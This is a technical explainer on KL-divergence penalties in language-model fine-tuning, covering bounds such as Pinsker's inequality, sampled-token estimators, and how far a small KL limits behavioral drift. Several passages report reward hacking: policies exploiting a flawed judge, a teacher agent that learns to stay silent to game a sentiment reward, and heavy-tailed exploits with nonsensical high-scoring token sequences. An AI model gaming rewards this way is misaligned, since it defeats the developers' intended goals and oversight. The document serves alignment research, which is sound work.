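# When cheap surrogates for KL regularization stop bounding behavioral drift

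## What a KL penalty does in fine-tuning and what it costs

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use the penalty in fine-tuning, when they adapt a trained model to a task, a style of answering or a set of human preferences. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the earlier model, normally frozen, is the *reference model*. The penalty is meant to limit *behavioral drift*, which is change, relative to the reference model, in the probability of particular outputs or kinds of output on the prompts that matter in use.

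Nobody has a practical way to compute the KL divergence between neural language models exactly over whole answers, and even the parts that can be computed exactly require a lot of computation. Training code therefore usually penalizes or monitors a *surrogate* that is easier to compute, such as an estimate from sampled text, a sum over only the most likely tokens, or a distance between the two models' internal states. Whether a low score on a surrogate still limits behavioral drift depends on what the surrogate leaves out.

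### From hidden states to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt plus the tokens generated so far form the *prefix*, and for any prefix the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, at each token position. A matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final hidden state into one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process.

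Fine-tuning changes these next-token distributions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF), or from a program, such as one that checks whether a mathematical result is right. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. For each answer, DPO takes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and its loss falls as this ratio grows for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

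### The divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe". The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the policy gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Then

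KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.70 · log(0.70/0.70) + 0.20 · log(0.20/0.29) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0 − 0.074 + 0.230 = 0.156 nats

The only positive term comes from "maybe", whose probability rose tenfold. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.085 nats, so the order matters.

The *reverse KL*, KL(policy ‖ reference), is an average over what the policy generates, and it is large when the policy often produces something the reference model almost never would. The *forward KL*, KL(reference ‖ policy), is an average over what the reference model generates, and it is large when the policy has stopped producing something the reference model often would. A second policy that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 almost never produces "no". Its forward KL is 0.74 nats, but its reverse KL is only 0.30. If it never produced "no", the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse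 KL would be only about 0.34.

### The penalized objective

The usual objective in RL rewards the policy for good answers and charges it for divergence:

maximize  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy(· | x) ‖ reference(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer the policy generates, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the second term, which is that a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists outputs of such runs, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer.

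The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy diverges from the reference model, but it doesn't cap the divergence. Lambert shows that the optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight. If one answer earns one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

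A KL penalty can allow large behavioral drift even when the KL and the gradients are exact. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best answer a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, first drives that probability down to an exponentially small value, while the average reward rises throughout. The penalty coefficient β must be small for the policy to come near the maximal reward, but a β that small has a noticeable effect only after the probability has collapsed.

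Developers can also let β vary. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how the first RLHF work on language models, from 2019, set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2 percent per update, raising it when the measured KL was too high and lowering it when it was too low. Most current code uses a small fixed β instead. With a controller, any error in the measured KL directly affects the strength of the penalty.

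### From whole answers to single tokens

The KL in the objective compares distributions over complete answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write it as a sum over all possible strings, of which there are infinitely many, and conclude that exact computation is out of reach for neural models. The chain rule of probability makes the problem manageable. The probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over positions, and

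KL(policy ‖ reference) = E over answers y from the policy [ Σₜ KL( policy(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ reference(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Each term inside the brackets is a finite sum over the vocabulary, just like the three-token example. The outer average still needs sampling. In practice, then, the best available version of "exact KL" is an exact next-token KL at prefixes sampled from the policy. Amini and colleagues prove that this version is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the simpler method, which looks only at the token the policy happened to draw.

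The terms add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over an answer of 500 tokens.

The identity also holds only if the prefixes come from the policy, which they usually don't in supervised settings. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) adds a KL term to the supervised loss and computes it from full logits on the training data. Token-level DPO (TDPO), as described in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025), sums the forward KL along the answers in the preference dataset. Both methods use complete next-token distributions, but neither computes the KL at prefixes that the policy generates and the dataset lacks.

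### Where the cost arises

In Lambert's example code, the policy generates a batch of answers. The code then runs the policy and the reference model over the finished text, converts both sets of logits to log-probabilities, and selects the values for the tokens that the policy generated.

One drawback of a KL penalty is that it requires memory for a second model. The frozen reference model needs no gradients or optimizer state, but its weights take up as much memory as the policy's. On small hardware, this can rule out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a science-reasoning model, dropped the KL term and the reference model because the policy and reference model did not fit together on the two H100 processors available.

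The KL penalty also requires a forward pass of the reference model over every answer. This takes far less time than generating the answer because the model processes all positions in parallel, but it recurs at every training step.

The last is the size of the output. At every position, each model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary. Gemma, Google's family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so an input of 1,024 positions gives about 262 million numbers per model, or roughly a gigabyte at four bytes each. Yin and colleagues use the 262 million figure to motivate a penalty on sparse features. Texts in agent training are much longer. The terminal-agent recipe *Tmax* (2026) limits responses to 65,536 tokens, and a response of that length would give 16.8 billion numbers with a vocabulary of Gemma's size.

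The raw count alone doesn't show how much this last overhead matters. Both models compute the full logit vectors anyway, because softmax needs every logit to normalize even one probability. Amini and colleagues accordingly say the exact next-token sum adds no computational overhead to the sampled version, whereas Yin and colleagues call the overhead of KL considerable. The disagreement is probably mostly about memory. The exact sum needs both models' vectors at once, and if training differentiates through the KL, gradients flow back through every entry. Software can process the positions in chunks, which lowers peak memory but still requires the arithmetic.

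The memory needed for the reference model also depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, called the adapter. Switching the adapter off gives back the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL term this way, which takes one additional forward pass and minimal extra memory. A surrogate that eliminates the reference model therefore saves the memory for a full set of weights in ordinary fine-tuning, but almost none under LoRA.

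### Who still uses the penalty

A KL penalty to a reference model remains the most common regularizer in RLHF, and Lambert finds it in most implementations as of 2026. Many developers have dropped it for RL on checkable tasks, where training runs are longer and rewards are harder to exploit.

Teams have removed the KL penalty for different reasons. Mistral removed it in *Magistral* (2025) because the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, which made the reference copy "a compute cost we find unjustified". *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing it to speed up improvement. Lambert adds the Kimi K2 to K3 recipes, which have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also reports that in experiments for *Tmax*, which he co-authored, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek kept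 the penalty, with a corrected estimator, but varied its strength by domain because a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), however, reports a benefit from a KL penalty in RL for turning questions into database queries. In a run without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token distributions are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stalled. The same configuration with the penalty coefficient β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero thereafter kept improving well past that point. This result covers one model on one task, and the benefit was continued exploration, which doesn't show whether the policy's other behavior stayed close to the reference model's.

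Kaczér and colleagues tested the KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning as a defense against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, produces harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The penalty was quite effective, but it also hampered learning on a synthetic arithmetic task that required behavior far from the original model's, as one would expect, because it discourages all change from that model, whether harmful or useful.

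For agents that use tools over many turns, researchers now focus on a different kind of drift, between the policy that generated a batch and the policy being trained on it. The generating policy may be several updates old, and the generation software may compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. *Tmax* masks tokens on which the two policies disagree too much, with a threshold of 0.1 on an approximate total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Such a rule limits each update but not the sum of the updates, so a run can satisfy it throughout and still finish far from where it started. Some developers still monitor the KL to the reference model without penalizing it. Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the logged KL climbs and then fluctuates as the reward rises.

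### What each surrogate saves

Those who keep the KL penalty, or only monitor it, seldom compute the full sum over possible next tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) attributes the difficulty of computing it to token-by-token generation and large vocabularies, and computes an exact sum over only the most likely tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) presents three estimators that need only the sampled token, alongside the full sum. Other substitutes compare the trained and reference models at a layer before the logits, or avoid running the reference model during training.

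| Surrogate | Cost it removes | Cost that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from sampled tokens | Holding and summing two vocabulary-sized vectors per position | Reference model and its forward pass |
| Divergence over the likeliest tokens (the *head*) | Most of each vector: k entries instead of the whole vocabulary | Reference model and its forward pass |
| Average over tokens or prompts | Forward passes on any prompts left out; otherwise very little | Every term that enters the average |
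| Distance between hidden states | The reference model's logits | Reference pass up to the last layer compared; stored hidden states |
| Distance between features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands | The reference model's logits, and most of the numbers to compare | The autoencoder; the reference pass, unless cached |
| Cached reference values | Reference model and its forward pass during training | One pass beforehand, plus storage |
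| Moving reference, such as a running average of the policy | Nothing by itself; it changes what the policy is compared with | A second set of weights and its forward pass |

Caching the reference model's log-probabilities removes the need to run that model during training, but it requires texts that exist before training begins, as in DPO. In RL, the policy generates new answers at every step, so their log-probabilities can't be cached in advance.

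## What a small KL divergence guarantees

Most of these substitutes save computation by leaving out part of the exact KL, so their value depends on what the exact KL guarantees. A KL of a few hundredths of a nat limits the change in any behavior that can be defined on the outputs, but this limit is very weak once the KL reaches a few nats.

### A limit on every behavior at once

An *event* is any set of outputs, such as all answers that contain an insult or all answers that refuse a request. Pinsker's inequality turns a KL value into a limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any one event:

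total variation ≤ √( KL / 2 )

Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two policies to √(KL/2), which is 0.1 when the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. If the reference model refuses 40 percent of the time, a policy within 0.02 nats of it refuses between 30 and 50 percent of the time. Either direction of KL gives this limit, because total variation is symmetric. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines total variation to be twice as large, so its version of the inequality has a different constant.

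The limit applies to categories of output as well as single outputs, because merging outcomes never raises the KL (the data-processing inequality). In the earlier example with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", the policy was 0.156 nats from the reference model. Merging "yes" and "no" lowers the KL to 0.144, with the policy giving the merged outcome a probability of 0.90 and the reference model giving it 0.99. Merging "no" and "maybe" instead lowers the KL to zero, because both models give that merged outcome 0.30.

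The inequality also holds for the results of any fixed process applied to the outputs, even if the process is random. The process could be a classifier that labels answers, a human rater, or a computer that runs the generated code, as long as it treats both models' outputs the same way. Developers therefore don't need to list the behaviors they care about in advance. But the KL has to be measured on the prompts in question, and a KL averaged over prompts limits only the average change.

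Pinsker's inequality follows from data processing. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) reduces the problem to two outcomes, in which an event either happens or doesn't. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) then shows that the two-outcome KL, as a function of the policy's probability u, has second derivative 1/(u(1 − u)), which is at least 4. Integrating twice from the point where the models agree on the event's probability shows that the KL is at least twice the squared difference in probability.

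### Rare behaviors

The two-outcome KL is more informative than Pinsker's inequality when the behavior is rare. If the reference model misbehaves with probability q and the policy with probability p, the full KL(policy ‖ reference) is at least

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

For q = 0.01 and p = 0.03 this is 0.033 − 0.020 = 0.013 nats. A KL of 0.013 nats therefore permits a 1 percent behavior to become a 3 percent behavior, but no more than that, whereas Pinsker's inequality alone would permit 9 percent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the two-outcome bound is always at least as tight as Pinsker's. It has no closed-form inverse, but a computer can easily find the largest p for a given KL:

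| KL(policy ‖ reference) | Largest change under Pinsker | Highest policy rate if reference rate is 50% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 60% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| 0.1 nats | 22 points | 72% | 8% | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 71 points | 100% | 36% | 16% |
| 5 nats | no limit | 100% | 100% | 62% |

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that the frequency of any behavior changes by at most 10 percentage points. Within that limit, a behavior that the reference model shows once in 10,000 answers can still become 63 times as frequent, so the guarantee is useless for an agent that might delete a user's files. Ensuring that such a rare behavior at most doubles in frequency would require a KL of about 0.00004 nats.

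Pinsker's inequality places no limit on total variation once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), always gives a bound below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds it tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. In practice it helps little, because at 5 nats it still allows an event's probability to change by 99.7 percentage points.

### The cost of making a behavior certain

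The smallest KL divergence that makes an event certain comes from keeping the reference model's relative probabilities inside the event and setting all other probabilities to zero. Van Erven and Harremoës show that this divergence is exactly ln(1/p), where p is the event's probability under the reference model. Five nats, the total in the earlier example of a 500-token answer, is therefore enough to make a behavior certain when its reference probability is 0.67 percent. Ten nats is enough for a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and twenty for 1 in 485 million.

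The same formula gives the reverse KL from removing a behavior. Suppose the reference model refuses 10 percent of a set of requests, and the policy never refuses but otherwise answers as before. The policy has raised the probability of not refusing from 0.9 to 1, so the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. The forward KL is infinite. Keeping the reverse KL near a tenth of a nat therefore does little to protect a safety behavior that appears in a minority of answers.

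### The test for a surrogate

A surrogate S inherits these guarantees only if

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ g(S)

for some known increasing function g with g(0) = 0, where both sides refer to the same prompts and prefixes. A small S then implies a small KL, and no event's probability can change by more than √(g(S)/2). If g contains an unknown constant, a developer can't convert a logged value of S into a limit. If g doesn't vanish at zero, a perfect score still leaves room for drift.

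A surrogate that is always below the KL can be small when the KL is large, even if it tracks the KL closely in ordinary runs. Suppose the reference model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.70, 0.2999 and 0.0001, and the policy swaps the last two. The KL is 2.4 nats, but a surrogate that treats "no" and "maybe" as the same answer is exactly zero. By the data-processing inequality, a small KL guarantees a small divergence on any coarser description of behavior, but the reverse does not hold.

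The Rényi divergences are a family indexed by an order α, with the KL divergence at α = 1. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that they never decrease as α rises. Any Rényi divergence S of order above 1 is therefore at least as large as the KL, so it bounds the KL with g(S) = S, although this doesn't make it easier to compute.

Total variation by definition limits how much the probability of any event can change, but it doesn't limit the KL. If the policy gives 1 percent probability to a token that the reference model gives zero, the total variation may be 0.01 while the KL is infinite. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) concludes that no general upper bound on KL from total variation exists. A bound does exist if no probability falls below some positive floor. In *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the KL is at most 2/floor times the squared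 total variation, provided the total variation is at most half the floor. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the floor can't exceed 1/256,000, so the result applies only to total variations below about two in a million.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to prefer the KL to total variation. It proves that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. Those are the actions to worry about if the reward is flawed. A finite reverse KL at least prevents the policy from producing any output that has zero probability under the reference. But softmax gives every token some probability, so for a language model the KL usually penalizes unlikely outputs without excluding them.

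### A penalty is not a cap

All of these limits start from a known KL value. A penalty with a fixed β sets how much extra reward offsets each unit of KL, but it doesn't set the KL itself. Making an event of reference probability p certain incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p), so it raises the objective whenever it increases the average reward by more than that. At β = 0.05, the penalty for turning a one-in-a-million behavior into a certainty is 0.69 units of reward.

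A bounded reward puts only a weak cap on the KL divergence. If a policy scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, its β · KL is at most its gain in average reward over the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL is therefore at most 1/β, which is 200 nats at β = 0.005.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a toy case in which a rare bad output takes over. The reference model produces a bad output with probability ε, and a flawed judge gives bad outputs γ more reward than good ones. With a penalty weight of β, the optimal policy's probability of a bad output is

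ε · exp(γ/β) / ( 1 − ε + ε · exp(γ/β) )

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, bad outputs make up 7 percent of the policy's answers at β = 0.5, 60 percent at β = 0.2 and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1. The judge looks accurate on samples from the reference model because 99 out of 100 are good outputs that it scores correctly. Dandapanthula and colleagues used labeled samples to correct the judge on a clinical note-writing task and a controlled test of sycophancy. Reward hacking persisted when the samples came from the reference model, but decreased when they were chosen to cover the outputs that training might favor.

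Cohen and colleagues report that once their agent finds a strategy with a high enough reward, "the fixed KL penalty becomes swamped and ignored". A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything, so they replaced the penalty with a policy architecture that can't exceed a given KL budget over a whole episode.

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation of up to 256 tokens, with the open model Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the reference model. A small sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to send empty replies until the transcript ended. The first few silent turns used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent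 added almost no KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of pairs and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent.

The KL divergence stayed within budget in every run. But a budget of 10 nats is enough for a pattern that the reference model produces in 1 of 22,000 answers to appear in every answer, and 20 nats is enough for far rarer patterns. A cap protects against a behavior only if it is small compared with ln(1/p), where p is the behavior's probability under the reference model. This applies to KL summed over the whole answer, not averaged per token.

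### KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The penalized objective equals −β · KL(policy ‖ posterior) plus a constant, so maximizing it means fitting the policy to the posterior, which is variational inference.

On this reading, the penalty lets the developer choose a target distribution and then approximate it, as well as stabilizing training. The developer can ask separately whether the target was wrong or the approximation poor. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and the model loses the variety it had. Filtering is the special case in which unacceptable outputs have a reward of minus infinity and all others zero. The posterior is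 then the reference model conditioned on acceptable output, and its KL divergence from the reference model is the ln(1/p) given earlier.

The Bayesian interpretation doesn't limit how far the policy can drift, though, because strong evidence can move a posterior far from its prior, and a small β makes the evidence strong. In the toy case, bad outputs rise from 1 percent to 99.6 percent because the Bayesian update, though correct, uses a bad likelihood.

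Some alignment researchers object that closeness to the reference model has no value in itself. The reference model learned much of its behavior from web text, including its falsehoods and insults. Developers who want varied answers could reward variety directly, and for many questions the right policy is to give the best answer every time. These critics still find the penalty useful in practice because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

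Defenders of KL regularization reply that developers can't always recognize the behavior they want to reward. If raters can't tell whether a complicated answer is true, a policy trained hard on their ratings will exploit their mistakes, and staying near existing text limits the damage. Some developers also want a model that predicts the world, and for them the reference distribution is close to what they want to preserve.

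That reply is sound to the extent that the reference model is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues point out that the reference model only imitates the people whose behavior one might trust. Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, and the penalty is supposed to make KL(policy ‖ reference) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people). Suppose people never take some action, while the reference model and the policy both take it 0.5 percent of the time. Then KL(people ‖ reference) is 0.005 nats and KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

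They also prove a stronger result about an idealized Bayesian imitator. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviors that people would never show, because it can't yet rule them out. If a policy switches to one of these behaviors, the KL divergence it adds depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the situation, and grows extremely slowly with more training data. The imitator in the proof is very different from any real network, but the silent teacher example shows that a real model can also allow a switch to simple behavior at a small KL divergence.

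Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns to it and puts the remaining probability on asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the KL to this reference is at least the KL to the people, so it passes the upper-bound test. However, they had no tractable way to build such a reference.

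### When rewards have heavy tails

If a score runs from 0 to 1, its average can't change by more than the total variation, so a small KL also limits the change in average score. This limit doesn't apply to unbounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with *heavy tails*, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. It proves that if the reference model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

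The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. A policy that raises the probability of a reward above one million to one in 100,000 increases the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

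These results are consistent with Pinsker's inequality, since 999 answers in 1,000 stay the same in the first case. The measured reward rises sharply while the KL stays near zero, but the policy is no more useful than the model it started from, which is what Kwa and colleagues mean by catastrophic. The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the harm done by individual answers is heavy-tailed, average harm can also grow without limit at a tiny KL.

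A cap on the KL doesn't solve this problem. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing, so real usefulness can grow too. Under a cap, they expect the policy to give up quality to make its rare exploits more extreme, because that raises the average reward at no extra KL. They argue this informally from a toy model and don't prove it.

With light tails, a bounded KL does bound the average reward. If the reward's error is also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL of over 13 nats but raise average reward by less than 0.03.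 However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the independence condition holds in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Bounding the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The policy that gained 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though the class excludes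 power laws such as 1/t³.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of answers. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar in a test where the extreme scores came from the reward model's own weaknesses, which the policy learned to exploit with nonsensical token sequences. Both experiments used another reward model, not human judgment, to check the results, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails on ordinary prompts.

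## Estimating KL from sampled tokens

A developer can use the guarantees of a small KL only if they know its value, and most training code estimates that value from the policy's own answers. At each position, the code compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token the policy sampled, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Such an estimate can equal the exact KL on average, but training relies on its gradient, which can be wrong or absent even when the value is right.

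### Three estimates from one token

Let r be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's (in earlier formulas, r stood for reward). Three estimates are common:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first follows directly from the definition of KL. The researcher John Schulman proposed k2 and k3 in a blog post as less noisy alternatives. For the earlier example with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", they come to:

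| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.45 | −0.372 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| "maybe" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.651 | 1.403 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | | 0.156 | 0.279 | 0.156 |

The averages of k1 and k3 equal the reverse KL of 0.156 nats, but the average of k2 doesn't. A single k1 value can be negative, although the KL can't be. The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages to zero under the policy because the reference probabilities sum to 1, so it leaves the average unchanged. It also cancels some of the noise when the two models are close. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, simulated a choice among 100 outputs. With few samples, k2 was more accurate than k1, but its error stopped shrinking as the number of samples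 grew because its average doesn't equal the KL.

### Placement in the loss or in the reward

Developers add the penalty to either the loss or the reward. If they put the estimate in the loss, the software differentiates it directly. If they put it in the reward, the software subtracts β times the estimate from the answer's reward and treats the result as a fixed number, which makes the sampled tokens more or less likely in later answers. Early RLHF work put k1 in the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, popularized k3 in the loss.

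For an estimate k whose average equals the KL, the correct gradient has two parts:

∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log policy(y) ]

The first part comes from changes in the estimate for a given token y, and the second comes from changes in how often the policy draws each token. Automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step, so an estimate in the loss supplies only the first part. An estimate in the reward supplies only the second.

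With k1, the first part is zero. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log policy(y), and its average is

Σ policy(y) · ∇log policy(y) = Σ ∇policy(y) = ∇1 = 0

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero and only adds noise, even though its logged value correctly tracks the drift. A controller that raises β when the logged KL is too high would keep raising it without reducing the drift. When k1 is in the reward, it supplies the second part of the KL gradient, which for k1 is the whole gradient.

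Differentiating k2 gives log(policy/reference) · ∇log policy(y), the same expression that k1 produces in the reward. So k2 in the loss has the correct reverse-KL gradient at any fixed prefix, provided the current policy drew the token. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) · ∇log policy(y). The term from the 1 averages to zero, which leaves −Σ reference(y) · ∇log policy(y), the gradient of the forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same results for all three estimates in the loss.

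The last column below shows the average derivative with respect to the logit of "maybe", the token whose probability rose tenfold. A larger derivative pushes that probability back down more strongly.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Push on "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.215 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.215 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.090 |
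| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.125 |

Putting k3 in the reward can drive the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the policy has cut the probability of "no" from 0.29 to 0.01, so r = 29. Then k1 is −3.4, which rewards "no" and helps restore its probability. But k3 is 24.6, which penalizes "no" and makes it even rarer.

Tang and Munos regard the effect of k3 in the loss as an accident. Multiplying the r − 1 term by a constant doesn't change the estimate's average, but it multiplies the average gradient by that constant. All of the pull toward the reference policy therefore comes from a term included only to reduce noise in the estimate.

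### What the forward-KL gradient permits

The forward KL mostly penalizes a policy for dropping behaviors of the reference model, so it gives little protection against new behavior. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty as π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where π_ref(y) is the reference probability of output y, r(y) is its reward, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

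Applying this formula to the earlier toy case, in which a flawed judge gives bad outputs one more point of reward than good ones, yields the following shares of bad outputs:

| Penalty weight β | Reverse KL, reference rate 1% | Forward KL, reference rate 1% | Reverse KL, reference rate one in a million | Forward KL, reference rate one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% | 0.0007% | 50% |
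| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 0.015% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 2.2% | 90% |

Under the reverse KL, the rarer a behavior is in the reference model, the rarer it is in the optimal policy, but under the forward KL, the bad outputs' share approaches 1 − β no matter how rare they were at first. Training might never reach this optimum, since the policy has to sample a one-in-a-million output before the reward can reinforce it. But if the policy finds that output, k3 in the loss does much less than the reverse KL to limit how often the policy produces it.

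Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and the correct per-token gradient gave similar reward at each level of KL. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of β.

The results differed when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL. The correct per-token gradient reduced this KL steadily, but putting k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also counted each token's effect on later prefixes reduced the KL faster. A per-token loss omits this effect, so it can put too small a penalty on an early token that adds little KL itself but leads to text on which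 the models disagree.

### Training results

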